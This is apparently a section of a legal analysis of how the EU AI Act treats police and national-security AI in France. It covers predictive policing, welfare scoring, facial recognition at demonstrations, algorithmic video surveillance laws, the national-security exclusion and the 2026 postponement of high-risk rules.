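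Predictions about places are a much bigger gap. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat them as outside the ban in principle, since the software scores a neighbourhood and not a person. The ban may still apply if police then use the area's score to profile individual residents. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out, so a court could disagree.

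La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) wrote that all the kinds of police AI it fights, "from AVS to predictive policing", seemed to be permitted. This overlooks Article 5(1)(d) of the Act. The claim is more accurate for the systems LQDN had been investigating, which calculate risk scores for geographical areas. LQDN thought that these systems also escaped the high-risk list, and the Act's wording supports this view because the entries on predicting crime refer to individuals. A police force that sends more patrols to a high-scoring district may therefore have no special duties under the Act, even if the score comes from years of heavy policing there.

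Blanvillain (2026) reported in *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* that French police had since started testing another kind of prediction, using AI to anticipate crowd movements and prevent riots. Article 5(1)(d) probably doesn't cover the software if it makes forecasts about crowds and not about particular people.

La Quadrature du Net's example of social scoring is the family-benefits agency, the Caisses d'allocations familiales (CAF). The agency scores each claimant's risk of errors or overpayments and uses the score to choose whom to check. LQDN argued that such scoring remains legal unless it is part of a centralised system that gathers data from different parts of life, such as work, school and the police.

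Article 5(1)(c) is somewhat broader than that. It bans scores based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics over time if they lead to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It also bans them if the bad treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour, wherever the data came from. The guidelines give an example that resembles the CAF, in which a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from facts with no apparent bearing on it, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The European Commission considers this prohibited, but accepts the use of relevant data that an agency has collected lawfully.

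The ban may therefore cover the CAF's score, depending on which data the score uses and how the agency treats the people it selects. LQDN was too quick to call the score permitted, though it was right that nothing in the Act forbids welfare scoring as such. Regulators have done little to settle such questions, and none had announced any action under Article 5 a year after the bans began to apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

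### One camera at a demonstration

The rules are easier to compare in a hypothetical case where a French city has a camera above a square in which several thousand people are demonstrating.

If French police connected a camera to software that compared each passing face with a photograph of a murder suspect, they would be using real-time remote biometric identification, which Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits unless an exception applies. The search could qualify because murder is listed in Annex II, but police would also need authorisation for it and a French law that permits live identification. France has no such law, so they can't do it. Even a new law could not let them search this way for people who had sprayed graffiti, because graffiti is not in Annex II.

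Two days later, police look at the footage, see a woman breaking a shop window, and compare her face with a database of photographs to identify her. The search is no longer "real-time", because the European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place. Once Article 26(10) applies, this first identification will probably need no authorisation, because the footage links her directly to an offence. If police then search other cameras to find out where she went, they will have to request authorisation within 48 hours. They will not be allowed to identify everyone in the square just for being there.

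French police can already compare faces with the photographs in the TAJ, a national file on suspects and victims. LQDN challenged this use of facial recognition before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and lost in 2022.

**Detecting crowd movement.** The software now looks only for a sudden rush and alerts an operator. It does not compare faces or infer anyone's race or opinions, so neither Article 5 nor Article 26(10) applies. The main limits come from data protection law and the French legislation on AVS. Until 2026 that legislation covered only sports, recreational and cultural events, which excluded political demonstrations. The government then proposed to include other events exposed to serious risks, such as an international summit. It did not mention demonstrations, but a prefect, who represents the state locally, might argue that a large march qualifies.

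The people in the square would notice no difference between the three uses, because the camera is the same. A change of software or settings could turn crowd detection into facial recognition, which is why LQDN opposes AVS even when it identifies nobody. The Act regulates each use separately, and it regulates crowd detection, which French law has allowed since 2023, the least.

### Algorithmic video surveillance in France

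The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance on images from fixed cameras and drones. The software could look for predefined events, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned object, to prevent terrorism and serious threats to safety. It could not use facial recognition, biometric identification or any biometric data, according to Vie publique's *Loi du 19 mai 2023 jeux olympiques et paralympiques* (2023). The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the trial with the one reservation that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

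The trial was to finish in March 2025. Shortly before that, members of parliament added an extension of the trial to a bill on transport security. In April the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited the decision in a submission on another law. The judges ruled on how parliament had passed the extension, not on whether AVS violates rights, so parliament was free to try again.

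Article 35 of the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps extended the trial. The Sénat recorded that the two chambers agreed on the article in a joint committee. The bill became law and set a new end date of 2027 for the trial.

Parliament replaced that date within months. The government's "RIPOST" bill on public order and everyday security included a further extension. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) persuaded a committee of the Assemblée nationale to delete the extension in June with *Amendement n° CL318*, arguing that evaluations had shown the trial to be ineffective. In July the government restored it with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which extends the trial to 31 December 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel approved most of the law on 14 August, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported.

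According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the new law also lets police use AVS around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, either permanently or in exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list of these sites. An authorisation can last three months, and a prefect can renew it for as long as the threat continues. LQDN concluded that the surveillance could become almost permanent, and noted that authorities had already found such risks at Taylor Swift concerts and football matches.

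The government argued that it had kept the original purposes and that using AVS in more varied places would produce better evidence for the final evaluation. Two senators who reviewed the 2023 law had recommended the wider scope. The argument about evidence has some merit, because a rapporteur told the Assemblée nationale that the earlier evaluations had allowed no definitive conclusions. But a trial normally ends if it fails to show a benefit, and weak results became a reason to continue and enlarge this one. That fits LQDN's complaint about a "strategy of small steps" better than the idea of an experiment.

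The joint committee on the RIPOST bill did reject an amendment by Paul Midy, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, to legalise software that detects suspicious gestures in supermarkets. La Quadrature du Net reported that the Conseil d'État and the CNIL had found these systems illegal, but that shops continued to install them on a large scale.

LQDN has had more success in court against individual towns, as in its case against Moirans. The town's software, Briefcam, lets an operator search hours of video for people or vehicles with particular features. The AI Act played no part in the ruling, since Moirans had chosen the software before LQDN sued in 2021, when the Act was at most a proposal. The ruling does not outlaw such software everywhere. According to a report to the Assemblée nationale, French law lets investigators analyse recordings automatically in criminal cases,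 under the CNIL's supervision.

### The debate on live facial recognition

France has not yet used the option Article 5(5) gives it. In June 2023, the same week that the European Parliament voted for a full ban, the Sénat passed a bill to trial facial recognition in public spaces, including limited live use, but the bill did not become law.

The technical obstacles to identifying people live on street cameras are shrinking. In October 2026, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) revealed that Toulouse had tested a controversial algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) program. It quotes a speaker who asked whether the system could recognise a passer-by from a photograph if the law allowed live searches in a terrorism case or another extreme situation. The speaker answered yes, saying "we are ready from a technological point of view".

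## The exemptions for police and national security

Article 5's rules on live facial recognition apply to the police, but an intelligence service can run the same software on the same camera for national security without following them, because Article 2(3) excludes such uses from the AI Act. LQDN criticised this exclusion and two narrower provisions: Article 49(4), which keeps police and migration systems out of the public part of the EU database, and Article 6(3), which lets a company decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk.

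### What the exclusion covers

The Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, which gives the text, adds that this holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor that analyses images for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

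The exclusion removes the bans as well as the lesser duties. The AI Act itself does not require an intelligence service acting within the exclusion to have a listed purpose for live facial recognition, get permission from a court or make an entry in the database.

Despite the word "exclusively", the exclusion depends on the purpose of each sale or use. Recital 24 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains how this applies to systems with more than one purpose.

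| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for national security | No |
| A company sells one system for both national security and policing | Yes, and the company must make it comply, but an intelligence service may still use it for national security outside the Act |
| An intelligence service uses a police system for national security | Not to that use |
| Police use a national-security system for ordinary law enforcement, even temporarily | Yes, and the police must make sure it complies |

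A company therefore cannot avoid the Act by also selling a police product to an intelligence service, but the Act does not cover the service's own use of that product. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) predicts that companies supplying both markets will need at least two versions of each system, one compliant and one not. The recital suggests that a single compliant version would be enough.

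The Act exempts national security but does not define it. Its definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, so whether the Act applies can depend on which of the two an activity counts as. Counter-terrorism can count as either. Article 5 lets police use live identification against a terrorist threat under certain conditions, which would make little sense if all counter-terrorism were outside the Act. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also investigates terrorist offences as a police force, so the Act could apply to some searches and not others by the same officers.

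La Quadrature du Net wrote that the Act frees intelligence agencies and the military "from all constraints". That is nearly right about the Act's own rules, but the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and other laws still apply. The association also placed the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(3), when it is in Article 2(6). That exemption covers only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a police trial on a real street would not qualify.

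### Police systems in the database

Providers of most high-risk systems, and the public authorities that use them, must register in an EU database. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can read.

These entries also contain less information. The full list of items is in Statewatch's *Annex II*, and Article 49(4) drops several of them for police and migration systems:

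- what data the system uses and how it works
- summaries of the assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection
- the grounds on which a provider has exempted it from the high-risk rules.

Supervisors will have to ask for this information, since they will not find it in the database.

LQDN was right that the transparency of police systems would be "extremely limited". Its claim that police escape a normal duty to publish their impact studies was less accurate, because other public authorities only have to enter a summary.

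Police have good reason to withhold the technical description of a tool, because a suspect who knows how it works may be able to avoid it. They have much less reason to hide the fact that they use facial recognition at all, since a suspect would learn little from this about any particular investigation. The legislators could have made each system's name, purpose and user public and kept the rest confidential.

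### The high-risk filter

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including several by police, that normally count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system does not, if the system only:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

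The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A program that sorts witness statements by date would probably pass the test, while one that scores how reliable the witnesses are would not.

LQDN described a further, more general exemption for any system that poses no significant risk, but the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 treat the four conditions as exhaustive, according to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the guidelines do not settle the matter, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. LQDN also omitted an important limit in Article 6(3), under which a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A program that gives individuals a risk score therefore can't use the exemption.

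The association had better grounds for objecting that companies make this decision themselves and need no approval before selling the system. In an internal document, the European Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies". For police systems, the filter and the closed database make each other worse, because a company can exempt its product and journalists and campaigners cannot look up that it has done so.

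### How governments won the exclusion

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only systems for military purposes. Governments added an exclusion for national security in the Council, where they negotiate behind closed doors. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors and spoke to people who took part in the negotiations. They published their findings with Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists.

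According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Less than three weeks later, the Council adopted a position that excluded national security from the Act. At a later meeting, eight governments supported the French position: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden. Parliament's position had kept the narrower military exclusion, but Parliament gave way in the trilogue. A source in Parliament told the journalists that the battle was "one of the toughest".

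In a note of 24 November 2023, the French government also asked to keep the option of searching for people who express a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing "a badge or accessory". It limited this to people who were involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk.

Maggiore and colleagues connect the note to the ban on inferring beliefs from biometric data, and conclude that police will be free to use systems that do this. That repeats LQDN's misreading of the exception for police. France may still have got much of what it wanted. A badge is not a biometric trait, so software that searches a crowd for a political symbol, without analysing anyone's face or body, probably falls outside the ban. Data protection law would still restrict such software, because its results reveal political opinions.

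Governments did not get everything they asked for. In late November 2023, France and six other countries wanted to lengthen the list of crimes for which police could use live identification, and several states wanted to add dozens. The final list was shorter than the one in the Commission's draft. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones, but Article 5 contains none.

Police also lobbied on their own behalf. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior officers connected to Europol, the EU's police agency. According to an internal document, the group's lobbying led to "important changes in the Council position", including on whether police would have to publicly disclose the AI systems they use. The group had reason to exaggerate its influence, but the final Act does keep those systems secret.

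In May 2024, eight months before the documents came out, LQDN had blamed France more than any other government. The documents largely support that judgement. However, France said the exclusion must be "maintained", which implies that it was already in the Council's draft, and at least eight other countries wanted it too. The minutes show that France pushed hard for the exclusion, but not that it would have failed without French pressure.

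### The case for leaving national security out

The governments' main argument rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 relies on this article and adds that national security has its own operational needs and national rules. For the military, it describes public international law as a more suitable framework.

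There are also practical reasons for the exemptions. An intelligence service can't describe its methods to a product-safety regulator as a company describes recruitment software, and a foreign service would learn a lot from even a short list of its tools. Many countries also have specialised bodies that oversee intelligence work. In France, an independent commission, the CNCTR, reviews requests to use surveillance techniques. Supporters can argue that such a body understands the work better than an authority set up to enforce the AI Act.

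On 15 November 2023, the French delegation also made a commercial argument, warning that companies might move to regions where "fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies. That may be a reason to loosen rules on companies, but it is unrelated to who is responsible for national security.

The treaty argument is the most serious of these, but it establishes only who is responsible for protecting the state. The governments also need to show that EU law stops applying whenever a government cites national security, and LQDN had already taken that question to court.

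### The 2020 judgment

French law required telecoms operators to keep records of everyone's communications, including who had contacted whom, when and from where, so that the authorities could consult them later. LQDN and other groups challenged the rules before the Conseil d'État, which referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. The Court answered them in October 2020 in *La Quadrature du Net and Others*.

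The Court held that the national-security exception covers only what the state does itself. If a government makes private companies collect or keep data, EU law applies to them, even when the purpose is national security. It also defined national security narrowly, as Verfassungsblog explains. National security concerns threats that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. Ordinary serious crime and the general risk of disturbances belong to public security.

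Article 2(3) seems to contradict the first part of this ruling, since it exempts both private companies and public bodies. Verfassungsblog argues that the Court's case law forms part of the EU's primary law, which overrides the AI Act. If so, a court could require a company that supplies AI to an intelligence service to follow the Act despite the exemption.

This is possible but far from certain. The Court was interpreting existing privacy law, whose exclusion lacks the phrase about the type of entity. The legislators were arguably free to give a new law a narrower scope. The treaties may stop a government from escaping EU rules that already exist, but that does not mean the EU must regulate every company that works for an intelligence service.

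The judgment probably limits the exclusion in two other ways. EU data protection law still applies when an intelligence service uses personal data that private companies collected, even where the AI Act does not. The Court's definition of national security also makes it harder for a government to apply the term to an ordinary protest or a series of burglaries.

LQDN's own case also shows the limits of relying on a definition. The Court allowed general data retention for a limited period if a state faced a serious threat that was present or foreseeable. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État decided that France faced such a threat and let general retention continue for national security, subject to regular review.

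### Hungary and the ban on Pride

Maggiore and colleagues warn that police with national-security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate or political demonstrations. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, disagrees. He is very critical of how states use algorithms, but told the journalists that it is wrong to conclude that "because there are exceptions then things are allowed". National constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights and may prohibit what the AI Act doesn't.

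Hungary is a good test of this argument. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that break the country's law against portraying homosexuality to minors, and the obvious target was Budapest Pride. The same legislation let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event, who risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

The national-security exclusion doesn't fit these rules. Hungary justified the ban on the march as child protection, and police who identify people to fine them are enforcing the law. Even if the government had invoked national security, a peaceful march falls far outside the Court's definition. The AI Act therefore applies, and whether police break it depends largely on when they identify the marchers. If they do so while the marchers are still in the street, they break Article 5, because attending a banned march is not on the list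 of serious crimes. Article 5's ban does not apply if they compare photographs afterwards, and the Act's special rule on searching recordings is not yet in force.

That second route would leave a gap in the AI Act, but it would not make the practice lawful, so Ekker is right about the law. Under EU data protection law, police would have to show the search was strictly necessary, which is hard to do for a minor fine. The European Convention on Human Rights also protects peaceful assembly and has no general exclusion for national security.

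His argument is less comforting to someone deciding whether to march. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the same journalists that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people most affected may not be able to complain. Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with a very large crowd, but people had to decide whether to go before police said they would not take action against participants. A clear ban in the AI Act would have given them a simpler rule to rely on than a combination of data protection law and human rights cases, though it would not have guaranteed their safety.

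### What changed in 2026

The EU postponed many of the Act's rules on police AI six days before they were due to apply. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law did not change the wording of Articles 2(3), 6(3) or 49.

The main change is that the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which National Law Review notes include law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *train de mesures omnibus numérique sur l'IA* (2026) cites late technical standards and countries' slowness in setting up their supervisory authorities as reasons for the delay. Until the new date, the Act does not require police to assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights or keep its logs. The amendment did not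 formally postpone the duty to register, but that duty depends on the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules do not apply yet, so the duty probably has little effect before December 2027. The existing bans in Article 5 still apply.

The amendment also shortened the registration form for systems that providers exempt through the filter. Under the final law, providers must still register these systems, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. They must still write down their assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. Police entries never included the reasons, so they lose only the list of countries.

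The rules do not apply straight away to high-risk systems sold before 2 December 2027, unless the company significantly changes their design. For systems intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030. Later copies of the same model qualify too. If a company sells a video-search program to one police force in November 2027 and another force buys the same program in 2029, neither force would have to comply until August 2030. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the postponement gives companies sixteen more months to release systems that benefit from it.

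AI in the EU's own large databases for policing and migration has until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act if it is in service before 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*. The Article 5 bans already apply to these databases, so the exemption is slightly narrower than the total exemption until 2030 that Statewatch describes.
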